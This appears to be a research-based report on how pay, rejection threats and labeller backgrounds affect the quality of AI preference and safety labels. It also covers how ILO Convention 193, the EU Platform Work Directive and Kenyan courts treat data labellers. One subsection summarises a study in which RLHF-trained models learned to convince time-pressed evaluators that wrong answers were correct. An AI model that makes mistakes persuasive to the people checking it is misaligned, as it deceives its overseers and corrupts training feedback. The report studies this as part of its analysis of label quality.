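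A bonus target can also be too high. Workers who had to find every mistake that others had found to earn a bonus showed no statistically significant improvement over those without a bonus. Some may have given up because they thought they couldn't earn it.

Checks also lose their value once workers know how to pass them. In the survey by O'Brochta and Parikh, 26% of the Indian workers passed questions that researchers used to detect people outside the United States. Asking workers about themselves is also unreliable. The review of Mechanical Turk cites a study in which 36% of workers with approval ratings below 95% said their rating was 95% or higher. Clients could avoid this problem by using the platform's own record of ratings.

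### Crowd workers who use language models

Since 2022, workers have also been able to paste tasks into a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues made the first estimate of how many did so. They had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. The study was small, and summarising suits chatbots particularly well, so the estimate was never a good guide to how often workers used one to draw boxes or compare answers. It is also a poor guide to the present, because models have improved so much since then.

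Chatbots weaken the usual quality checks. A model can answer many gold questions correctly, so a worker may pass without reading them. If three workers use the same model, the client pays three people for one model's answer. Time spent on a task also becomes a less useful sign of care, because a worker can wait a few minutes before submitting a finished answer.

Higher pay for each task does not remove the temptation to use a chatbot. Suppose a summary pays 10 cents and takes five minutes to write, or one minute with a chatbot. A worker can earn $1.20 an hour honestly or $6 with the chatbot. If the client doubles the payment, the worker can earn $2.40 or $12, so using the chatbot still earns five times as much. Paying by the hour would remove that advantage, but the client would then need another way to check how much work people did.

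A good model might well answer routine questions more accurately than a tired worker. Using a model does more harm when the client wants a human opinion, because the model's answer isn't one, even if it reads well.

### When does better pay improve the work?

Ho and colleagues offer a simple model of how workers decide how much care to take. A worker who produces work of quality q expects to gain:

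U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) - c(q)

Here p is the basic payment and b is the bonus. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of how likely work of quality q is to earn each payment, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The worker chooses the quality that makes U largest.

A hypothetical worker can do a task quickly or carefully. Quick work takes effort the worker values at 10 cents, and careful work takes 20 cents' worth. The worker thinks the client will accept quick work 80% of the time and careful work 95% of the time. If there is a bonus, quick work has a 20% chance of earning it and careful work a 60% chance.

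| Offer | Gain from quick work | Gain from careful work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 30 cents | 27.5 cents |
| $1.50 | $1.10 | $1.225 |
| $1.50, guaranteed | $1.40 | $1.30 |
| 50 cents guaranteed, plus a possible $1 bonus | 60 cents | 90 cents |

Raising the payment from 50 cents to $1.50 gives the worker a reason to be careful instead of rushing. But if the client guarantees the payment regardless of quality, rushing pays better, however high the payment is. A guaranteed 50 cents with a bonus for quality makes careful work worthwhile and costs the client less. Ho and colleagues found this pattern in the proofreading experiment.

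The model assumes that extra effort improves the result, and for some tasks it hardly does. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks, each with a basic payment of 50 cents and a possible $1 bonus for quality:

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more found per minute | 1.3 more found |
| Comparing pictures | Yes, 0.17 more right per minute | More pairs right |
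| Typing out handwriting | No clear link | No significant effect |
| Typing out accented speech | No clear link | No significant effect |

The 220 people who typed out handwriting had little room to improve, since they got about 95% of the words right without a bonus. Workers who transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents had more room to improve, with only 75% of the words right without a bonus, but none of three different bonus targets helped. That experiment had 400 workers, so a large effect would probably have shown up. The workers seem to have been doing their best already. A client with heavily accented recordings needs people who know the accent, and better pay will help only if it attracts or keeps them.

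Ho and colleagues suggest a low-cost test before offering bonuses, in which a client gives the task to a few people at a fixed rate and checks whether those who take longer do better. A link wouldn't prove that spending more time improves the work, because slow workers may differ from fast ones in other ways. But if there is no link, a bonus is unlikely to help.

The client must also be able to tell good work from bad. In all four tasks, the researchers had a correct answer to check the work against. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* points out that earlier studies of pay also relied on such tasks, and that researchers often have no correct answer when they ask people to react naturally to something. If careful and careless work are equally likely to be accepted, higher pay gives workers no reason to be careful, except perhaps goodwill.

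Goodwill may affect the quality of work more in longer jobs. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on oDesk, now Upwork, in which people who accepted a three-hour job at $3 an hour and then learned they would get $4 did better work than people who expected either rate from the start. Ho and colleagues tried a surprise bonus in a nine-minute task on Mechanical Turk, and it worked no better than advertising the same total upfront.

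Workers who expect more work from a client have another reason to take care. In the example, quick work at 50 cents left the worker only 2.5 cents better off than careful work. Suppose that a rejection would also cost the worker 20 cents in future earnings, through a lower rating or the loss of a regular client. Careful work reduces the chance of rejection by 15 percentage points, which is now worth an extra 3 cents, so it becomes the better choice even at the same pay.

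A worker who depends on a platform may therefore do accurate work for very little money. In the longer experiment, pay strongly affected whether people thought they had been treated fairly, but hardly affected how well they worked. A client that checks only label accuracy could easily miss that its workers think they are underpaid.

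## Do the quality findings hold for preference and safety labels?

The quality findings apply only partly to preference and safety labels. Most experiments on pay and accuracy used tasks with a known answer, such as finding spelling mistakes, but these labels often have no known answer because reasonable people can disagree about which of two replies is safer.

In the example of the barking dog, nearly everyone would reject the answer that names a sleeping tablet. But suppose both answers refuse, and one adds that poisoning a dog is a crime. One labeller may find the warning sensible and another may find it insulting to someone who only wants to sleep. A researcher testing whether better pay improves such labels would first have to decide which labeller was right.

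### How often do labellers agree?

When a label has no known correct answer, researchers usually measure how often people agree on it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group used only for evaluation agreed about 77% of the time. In Anthropic's early project, reported the same year, the researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

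Newer studies have found both more agreement and less. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers safety decisions about text and images, two people chose whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse each case. They chose the same action in 85.5% of 27,819 cases. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts hardly agreed about the quality of replies on mental health, and disagreed most about those on suicide and self-harm.

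These results are hard to compare, partly because people sometimes agree by chance. Two people who each toss a coin between two answers will agree half the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, Anthropic's 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and OpenAI's 73% gives 0.46. One set of yes-or-no checks in *Guarding with Judgment* had 89.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.79, though that task may have been easier.

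Even a corrected agreement rate doesn't show how many labels are right. If every comparison has a right answer and each labeller independently finds it 75% of the time, two labellers will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), almost exactly Anthropic's rate. But they would agree just as often if nobody was wrong and three-quarters of people preferred one of the replies. If labellers who were right 75% of the time all made the same mistakes, they would always agree, but a quarter of their labels would still be wrong.

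The mental-health study used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies, rather than from the raters or from chance. For ratings of how well replies kept to proper boundaries, it was only 0.087. Averaging several people's ratings helps, but slowly. If the correlation is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

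kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability (r) is 0.087, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.22, and it would take about 42 raters to reach 0.8. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* points out that the average may also represent a view that none of the raters holds.

Since even experts disagree this much, disagreement alone is not a sign of careless or unskilled work.

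### Why do they disagree?

Better pay can remove only some causes of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in preference data came from factors such as unclear tasks or the style of the replies, not from simple noise. Two people can read both replies carefully and still choose differently because one likes short answers.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish between misunderstood tasks, unclear rules and differing values. They reanalysed part of DICES, a collection of conversations in which users tried to provoke chatbots. For each of 350 conversations, 123 people had judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. The researchers worked out a simple set of rules that would produce ratings similar to each person's, then compared those rules with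 ones based on safety experts' ratings.

They found all three causes. Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and the safety policy was unclear about whether that was acceptable.

Groups of people also differed in their judgements. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly, talked about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider the reply unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

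Higher pay might encourage labellers to read the instructions properly, but they still won't know whether a chatbot may change the subject unless the developer tells them. Many developers leave such questions unanswered. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which of their aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, should come first when those aims conflict.

### Random errors and shared errors

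Labelling mistakes do more harm when many people make the same ones. Consider first a group of labellers who sometimes click on the wrong answer by accident. If p is the share who truly prefer answer A, and e is the share of choices flipped at random, the share who appear to prefer A is:

p(1 - 2e) + e

If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 10% of choices are flipped, 74% appear to prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which links people's choices to the reward model's scores, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

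| Choices flipped at random | Share who appear to prefer A | Learned gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The reward model still scores A higher as long as fewer than half the choices are flipped, but by a smaller margin. A developer can make up for the flipped choices by buying more labels. With 10% flipped, the developer needs a little under twice as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer most people prefer.

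More labels don't help if the errors all favour the same answer. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a frank answer about how vets sedate dogs, and the rest prefer a refusal. Regardless of their own preference, 30% of the labellers choose the refusal because they believe the client wants it. Only 42% then choose the frank answer, and the reward gap the model learns between the two answers moves from 0.41 in favour of the frank answer to 0.32 against it. Extra labels from the same people would only make this wrong estimate more precise. If that 30% had chosen at random instead, the frank answer would still have won with 57%.

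Repeated labelling has the same weakness. If three labellers are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 75% when they all make the same errors. Most real groups probably fall in between.

Errors that look random can also be biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently people rated similar content. One person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, but 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In 29% of the 281 cases where someone rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the harm ratings differed by more than 15 points.

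These inconsistencies did not cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. In small samples, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographics, politics and psychology did not predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not easily have screened these people out when hiring.

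This means a developer can't assume that unreliable ratings will average out. But the less consistent people weren't necessarily wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link.

### Does fear of losing pay make workers guess?

Workers who may lose a payment for a "wrong" label have a reason to give the answer the client seems to want. If many of them make the same guess, their labels will share an error that repeated labelling can't remove.

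*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, concludes that the threat of non-payment forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants". It cites three studies from 2022 for this claim, but some support it better than others.

The most direct support comes from *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), which draws on interviews with ten workers at an outsourcing firm in Argentina and 33 on three platforms in Venezuela, and on the instructions that clients gave to workers. One client wrote that it valued workers' individual opinions, then warned that anyone giving low-quality answers would be "banned and not paid".

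A Venezuelan worker, called Gonzalo in the study, had to decide which social media posts were hateful. The client's examples were simpler than the real posts, so he had to interpret the context himself. If the client disagreed with him, it would mark his work wrong. He thought the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latin American might. In another task, the client told workers not to count a type of antisemitic content as racist.

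Miceli and Posada conclude that fear of losing work or pay made these workers more obedient, even when the instructions looked arbitrary. The Venezuelans earned an average of about $20 a week on the platforms, while the country's minimum wage, by Miceli and Posada's figure, was about $1 a month.

But the interviews don't show how often workers chose a label they disagreed with. The researchers recruited the Venezuelans partly through online groups where workers warn each other about bad tasks, and members of such groups may worry more about bans than other workers. Most of the Argentine workers said they would follow the client's view when unsure, because the client knew what it was building and how it planned to sell it. They may have been deferring to the client's knowledge rather than acting out of fear, which would produce the same labels.

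The second study gives weaker support. In *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 Indian data labellers, most of whom worked or had worked for labelling firms. One described a client who rejected images because the labels did not separate dry grass from gravel, which the original guideline did not require. This is good evidence that clients penalise workers for failing to guess an unwritten rule, but this rule has little to do with culture. The third study, by Varanasi and colleagues, concerns low-income women's experiences of crowd work.

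*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how people label data, cites further evidence that workers guess what the client wants. Workers often see the client as better informed, so when an item is ambiguous they try to judge it as the client would. The guide also cites a finding that 94% of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, so their fear of rejection is realistic.

There is direct evidence that clients threaten not to pay, that workers worry about this, and that some try to guess what the client wants. The claim that their guesses match often enough to change a model is an inference, and nobody appears to have measured this in preference data.

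The inference is plausible because workers often share information. Some Venezuelan workers wrote each other guides in Spanish that explained the labels and how to keep a high accuracy score. The guides helped workers with limited English, but if a guide's author misunderstood the client, everyone who relied on it could make the same mistake. At the Argentine firm, teams met before a project to make sure everyone thought about the task the same way.

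*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which workers were asked to label statements on controversial topics as they thought most other workers would. The labels became more consistent, so guessing other people's answers can raise agreement. The experiment was not about pay, and greater consistency does not show that the labels were better.

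Shared errors can also have causes unrelated to pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to identify hateful tweets directed at women. How often they agreed with experts depended partly on the workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes. If most of a workforce shares an attitude, its labels will probably be biased in the same direction, whatever the pay.

Labellers who check a model's suggestions may repeat its errors too. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Three people checking the same bad suggestion may therefore all approve it.

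### Isn't following the guideline the job?

A client could reply that it pays workers to apply its rules, not to express their opinions. An engineer at a German company told Miceli and Posada that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." A Venezuelan platform told workers that a self-driving car might learn to treat a police car as an ordinary car if they labelled it as one. Few people would want each labeller to use their own definition of a police car for this task.

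When the client has a clear rule that covers the case, conforming to the client's view is the same as being accurate. For example, a developer may decide that its chatbot should never suggest a sedative for someone else's dog, and a labeller who disagrees should still apply the rule. Fear of rejection might even improve the labels in such cases, as it did when workers searched for spelling mistakes.

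The answer is less convincing when the guideline doesn't cover the case, because the client can't tell the labeller's guesses from correct applications of its rules. In the example of the chatbot that changed the subject, a labeller who guesses that the client wouldn't mind may hide a gap in the policy that the client would have wanted to know about.

It also fails when the client wants to learn what people think, as Anthropic did in its early project. A client that asks workers for their own opinions but threatens to withhold payment for bad ones gives them a reason to hide their views, and if they do, the client loses the information it is paying for.

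Clients could reduce the problem by telling workers whether they want a rule applied or a personal opinion. They could also let workers flag cases the guideline does not settle, and pay for those flags as for any other answer.

### Safety ratings across countries

When a developer collects opinions, the results depend on whom it asks. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which crowd workers from 50 countries rated the toxicity of social media comments. Average ratings differed significantly between countries, but ratings varied more between individuals than between countries.

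Davani and colleagues published a larger dataset, D3CODE, in 2024. It contains ratings of about 4,500 sentences by more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. Judgements of what was offensive varied substantially between regions, and raters' moral values helped explain the differences. The DICES analysis by Oesterling and colleagues compared raters by age, gender, education and ethnicity rather than by country, so it can't show whether Kenyans and Americans would judge a chatbot differently.

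Such differences have the same effect as shared errors if a developer hires labellers in one country and sells its model in another, even though they are not errors. In an invented example, 60% of users in Brazil would find a reply acceptable, but only 45% of labellers in the Philippines do. Even if the developer hired a thousand Filipino labellers and paid them well, the majority would still probably give the wrong answer for Brazil.

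The same reasoning can favour labellers in developing countries over better-paid people elsewhere. Munir and colleagues cite research in conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71%, and argue that local experts had to discuss the context to resolve it. But here too, nationality can't replace testing each labeller, because individuals differ more than countries do.

Majority voting can hide these differences. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had accepted. A model trained only on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups objected. A developer that keeps the individual ratings and records who gave them can at least see the disagreement before deciding what to do about it.

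### Convincing answers and too little time

The answer being judged can also mislead many labellers at once. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long texts, so the researchers knew the right answers.

After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions about texts and 18 on the programming problems. Models have improved greatly since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models. But the problem may remain wherever an answer is easier to make convincing than to check.

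A majority vote gives little protection against persuasive mistakes, because three careful people may well all be fooled by the same one. If they are, the reward model learns from their labels to rate such answers highly, and the next round of training produces more of them.

Low pay might make this worse, since Litman found that low-paid crowd workers spent less time on each question. But Wen and colleagues did not vary pay, so their experiment doesn't show whether better-paid people would have caught more mistakes.

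### Do labellers' word choices reach the model?

Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve". According to one popular explanation, the models picked the word up from labellers in African countries where it is more common in formal English. This is possible in principle, because workers who write example answers put their own words into the training data, and those who compare answers can favour replies that contain words they like.

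In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward used versions of Meta's Llama model to identify words that training on human feedback might have made more common. When they imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between variants of a text, participants systematically preferred variants containing some of these words.

The experiment supports the idea that labellers' tastes can influence a model's vocabulary. It does not show that "delve" came from workers in a particular country, because developers have not disclosed who made most of their preference labels or where those workers lived. People in many countries may regard words like "delve" as a sign of good writing.

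If many labellers share a small preference, their preference labels can give the model a noticeable habit, even if no individual label looks wrong. A client that checked each comparison separately would probably never notice the shared preference.

### How can a client pay for good judgement?

A client that pays only for labels matching a reviewer's answer rewards workers for predicting that answer. Suppose a labeller thinks answer A is safer but believes there is a 70% chance that the reviewer will choose B. If a matching label pays 10 cents, choosing A earns 3 cents on average and choosing B earns 7. Doubling the payment increases the advantage of choosing B from 4 cents to 8, so higher pay can strengthen the incentive to conform.

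Paying the same amount for every label removes the incentive to predict the reviewer's answer, but it also removes the financial reason to take care. A bonus for accuracy worked for proofreading, but it requires a known correct answer. A bonus for agreeing with other labellers would lead workers to predict the majority's answer instead of the reviewer's.

Two theoretical papers from 2025 propose bonus schemes for preference labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues model a company that can check only a sample of each labeller's work and pays a bonus based on the results. In their model, the company needs both a way of assessing labellers and a suitable contract. They show that, as the sample grows, a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal result faster than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold.

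In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the questions a company uses to check labellers' work should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks, so that labellers can't tell which ones are checks. In experiments with preference data, such questions were better at revealing how labellers behaved than the attention checks common in surveys.

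This could catch people who choose at random. It is much less useful for difficult safety judgements, because the questions with the most certain answers are those nearly everyone agrees on. A labeller could answer all of these honestly, earn the full bonus and still guess what the client wants on debatable ones. But if the bonus depended only on clear cases and the client stopped rejecting labels on debatable ones, workers would at least be free to say what they thought about the debatable cases.

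Clients can also repeat a few items to check whether each labeller gives the same answer again, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. This doesn't require an agreed answer, so it doesn't penalise labellers for unusual views. But it can't detect a labeller who consistently misreads the rules, and if clients paid for consistency, labellers could memorise their earlier answers.

No published study appears to have randomly varied labellers' basic pay in an RLHF task and measured the effect on the reward model. The claim that low pay makes safety labels worse and the claim that it makes no difference therefore both rest on interviews and on experiments with other kinds of task.

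Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same comparisons to randomly assigned groups of labellers, varying the pay and whether a reviewer could reject the work. Some comparisons would have clear answers and others would be debatable, and the labellers would give their own opinions confidentially afterwards. If low pay causes carelessness, the poorly paid groups should make more mistakes on the clear comparisons. If fear of rejection causes conformity, labellers whose work could be rejected should more often give labels that differ from their own opinions on the debatable comparisons, and those labels should shift in the same direction.

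## Do the rules written for platform workers cover contracted labellers?

Rules for platform workers cover contracted labellers only in part. The first global treaty on platform work, which is not yet in force, applies to people who label data on open and managed platforms, but probably not to most of those employed by an outsourcing firm. The European Union's law on platform work protects only people working inside the EU. In Kenya, workers have instead gone to court to hold the client responsible.

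### What Convention 193 requires

The ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the kinds of online work the convention covers. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, voted against it. Bangladesh abstained, and so did India, according to Bot Populi.

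Three definitions in the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) determine who is covered. A digital labour platform is a business that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, at the request of whoever receives the service. A digital platform worker is anyone employed or engaged to do that work, whatever their employment status. An intermediary makes a worker's labour available to a platform, either through contracts with both of them or as a link in a subcontracting chain between them.

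De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the definition of a platform as excluding job boards that only publish adverts. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and tends to read unclear passages in workers' favour.

Under Article 10, countries must ensure that all platform workers receive what they are owed on time and in full. Employees must also get at least the minimum wage, if there is one. For self-employed workers, a government only has to "give consideration" to whether the minimum wage should apply, so it could decide against applying it and still comply.

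An earlier draft went further and would have had countries extend the minimum wage to the self-employed "to the extent possible and as appropriate". Even that wording created no enforceable floor, according to Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026). De Stefano still considers the final version a step forward, because it makes the pay of self-employed people a matter for wage policy. But labellers can't use it to enforce a minimum rate, because it only requires countries to consider the matter.

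The Convention also leaves open whether unpaid time counts. The International Trade Union Confederation had asked for pay to cover all the time workers are at a platform's disposal (ITUC, 2025). The final definition covers only pay that the law, a collective agreement or a contract already makes due. Workers in the ILO's 2017 survey averaged 20 unpaid minutes for each paid hour. If a country counted only paid time, a worker with that average on a minimum wage of $1.20 an hour would effectively earn 90 cents an hour.

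Articles 13 and 15 deal with algorithmic management. Before people start work, a platform must tell them that it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work, and how far these systems affect their working conditions. Bot Populi points out that Article 13 doesn't specify what data or aims the platform must disclose. A platform might therefore comply by telling labellers that software scores their accuracy and that low scores mean fewer tasks, without revealing how the software calculates the scores.

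Article 15 applies when an automated system generates a decision. Workers can ask for a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if the decision makes them lose money they are due, their account or their contract. The platform must provide "appropriate human involvement".

Bot Populi and De Stefano disagree about how much this gives workers. Bot Populi warns that a person might approve the software's decision without examining it. It also warns that self-employed workers might not have these rights, because Article 15 tells countries to take employment status into account. De Stefano argues that status can affect how the rights work but not whether a worker has them, and that a real review requires someone who can reverse the decision. De Stefano's reading fits better with the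 rest of the Convention, which covers workers regardless of status, but national lawmakers and courts will decide.

Under Article 24, countries that allow intermediaries must decide which duties fall on the platform and which on the intermediary, but the article sets no rule for dividing them.

### Three labellers under the Convention

The Convention covers a self-employed crowd worker in Dhaka who labels pictures on an open platform if the platform handles payments and ranks workers automatically. It does not give that worker a right to the minimum wage.

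In the earlier example, a client rejected 50 tasks because of a mistake in its own instructions. If a person at the client made that decision, Article 15 gives the worker no right to a review, because no automated system generated it. If the platform's software then shuts the worker out of better-paid tasks, they can ask why. The platform could correctly answer that their rating is 92.4% and the client requires 95%, but that answer would not restore the rating.

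A contractor in Nairobi who works from home for a managed platform has a stronger case. The platform tests the contractor, assigns projects and sets the pay, so it clearly organises the work. Article 9 requires countries to classify workers mainly according to the facts, rather than what the contract calls them. De Stefano suggests that someone who can't negotiate prices or build up their own clients may really be an employee. The contractor's freedom to choose hours and projects would count against this. If a court still found the contractor to be an employee, they would be entitled to any applicable minimum wage.

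The right to a review could also help if the platform's software suspended the contractor's account and withheld their earnings. The Outlier worker in India who lost about three days' pay might have benefited if India had ratified the Convention and software had made the decision.

The third labeller is employed by an outsourcing firm in Nairobi that sells labels directly to an AI developer. They may have a fixed-term contract, health insurance and the protection of Kenyan employment law, but may not be a "digital platform worker".

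| | Open platform | Managed platform | Outsourcing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Convention apply? | Yes, unless the site is just a job board | Yes | Doubtful |
| Is there a right to the minimum wage? | Only for employees | Only for employees | Yes, under national law where a minimum applies |
| Must workers be told about automated scoring? | Yes | Yes | Only if the firm counts as a platform or works for one |
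| Can workers get lost pay reviewed? | If software made the decision | If software made the decision | Only if the Convention applies and software made the decision |

### Why an outsourcing firm may not count as a platform

The rules cover the Nairobi employee only if there is a platform somewhere in the chain. The developer is unlikely to be one, because it receives the labelling service rather than organising it for someone else. The outsourcing firm can be an intermediary only if it supplies workers to a platform.

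That leaves the possibility that the firm is itself a platform. It organises paid work at a client's request and may use software to calculate targets. The Convention covers people who are "employed or engaged", so an employment contract doesn't exclude anyone. On a literal reading, a firm that relied heavily on automated decisions could count as a platform.

But this reading would cover many ordinary companies. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% worked in firms that used at least one tool for algorithmic management, and the average in the European countries was 79%. If using such software made a company a platform, many call centres and cleaning contractors would be platforms too. Governments that ratify a treaty on the platform economy are unlikely to accept so broad a definition. The article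 treats the Convention as limited to platforms, and suggests using the Convention's rules on explanation and review as a model for other employers.

Before the vote, Privacy International and two other groups asked negotiators to remove the phrase about a "recipient or requestor" from the definition of a platform. They feared that it would limit the Convention to marketplaces that connect workers with customers, and exclude people who work through subcontractors. The final text kept the phrase almost unchanged. Its definition of an intermediary covers subcontractors, but only where the subcontracting chain leads to a platform.

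Equidem's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Must Include Outsourced and Migrant Workers* made a similar case during the negotiations, based on testimony from hundreds of workers in 12 countries, including Kenya. It described platform companies that controlled people's work through software while leaving legal responsibility to outsourcing and staffing firms. The Convention partly addresses this concern, but it does less for labellers whose firm deals directly with a developer, because no platform company is involved.

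Coverage could be arbitrary. Suppose two people in an outsourcing firm's Nairobi office compare chatbot answers for the same wage. One gets tasks from a managed platform that hired the firm to supply labellers. The Convention covers that person because the firm is then an intermediary. The other gets tasks from a developer that bought the labels directly from the firm, and may not be covered.

Ordinary employment law still protects labellers whom the platform rules leave out. They mainly lose the right to know how software scores them and to have some of its decisions explained. Even these rights might not help much with their main worry, whether the firm will renew their contract. If a manager makes that decision after looking at the scores, the firm can say that no automated system generated it.

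The Convention also does little to limit the power of clients. Article 24 divides responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, and gives none to the company that ordered the work. Even if the Convention had covered Sama's labellers, Meta could still have ended its contract as it did in April 2026.

### Has any country ratified it?

No country appears to have ratified the Convention by early December 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* gives no date for its entry into force. It will come into force 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so the earliest possible date is December 2027. It will then bind only the countries that have ratified it.

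In September, unions in Mauritius met the labour minister to press for ratification of the ILO convention, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Mauritius matters for data labelling because it is one of the three African countries where Pidoux and colleagues found the headquarters of outsourcing firms. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, considers ratification unlikely in the United States and more likely in many European countries, in its *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

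European ratification might help some labellers outside Europe. Countries that ratify the Convention must apply it to platforms operating in their territory as well as to people working there. A Kenyan contractor for a platform based in Europe could therefore argue that the European country must regulate how the platform treats them. Article 19 weakens that argument because it gives preference to the law of the country where the work is done. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform economy?* says only that cooperation between countries is particularly relevant when platforms work across borders.

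After consulting employers and workers, governments can also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where substantial special problems arise. They will have little official guidance on the details, because negotiators ran out of time to finish the non-binding Recommendation that the ILO had planned to go with the Convention.

### The EU's directive stops at the border

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives workers stronger rights than the Convention. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can also take their ratings and reviews with them, and the platform must send the data directly to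 another company if a worker asks. This would reduce one of the main reasons crowd workers depend on a platform, at least if other platforms took imported ratings into account.

The directive applies only to platform work "performed in the Union", wherever the platform is based, so it does not cover a labeller in Nairobi. An American platform must respect the directive's rights for a contractor in Lisbon, but a German platform need not do so for one in Nairobi, even if both contractors are working on the same project.

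Within the EU, the directive may cover more outsourced labellers than the Convention would. A company can count as a platform even if it uses automated systems only to monitor workers, and "automated decision-making" includes software that only supports a human decision. An outsourcing firm in Lisbon that delivers labels online and tracks its staff's speed could arguably qualify. But the same objection applies, because this reading would also make platforms of many ordinary service companies.

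The directive is also firmer about subcontracting. People hired through an intermediary must have the same level of protection as those hired directly, and countries must use joint and several liability where appropriate. Under joint and several liability, a worker owed €600 by an insolvent subcontractor could claim the full amount from the platform. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a stricter proposal by the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, to make food delivery platforms employ their workers directly.

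EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that three countries, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, had adopted the required laws. About half of the others were still debating theirs.

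### Suing the client in Kenya

Kenyan courts have so far given outsourced workers a more direct way to pursue the client than either set of platform rules. Daniel Motaung, whom Sama dismissed after he tried to organise a union, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. More than 180 other Facebook moderators who had lost their jobs brought a second case in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that did not operate in Kenya. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases to continue.

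The ruling settled only that the workers could sue Meta in Kenya. They still had to show that Meta was legally responsible for how Sama and Meta's other contractor had treated them. The cases are about content moderation, but labellers whose client controls their work from abroad could make the same argument about jurisdiction.

Whether Meta is also liable in these cases became more important when Sama went into liquidation in 2026. Meta could afford to pay, whereas a worker who wins a claim against Sama alone has to wait with its other creditors and may get little or nothing.

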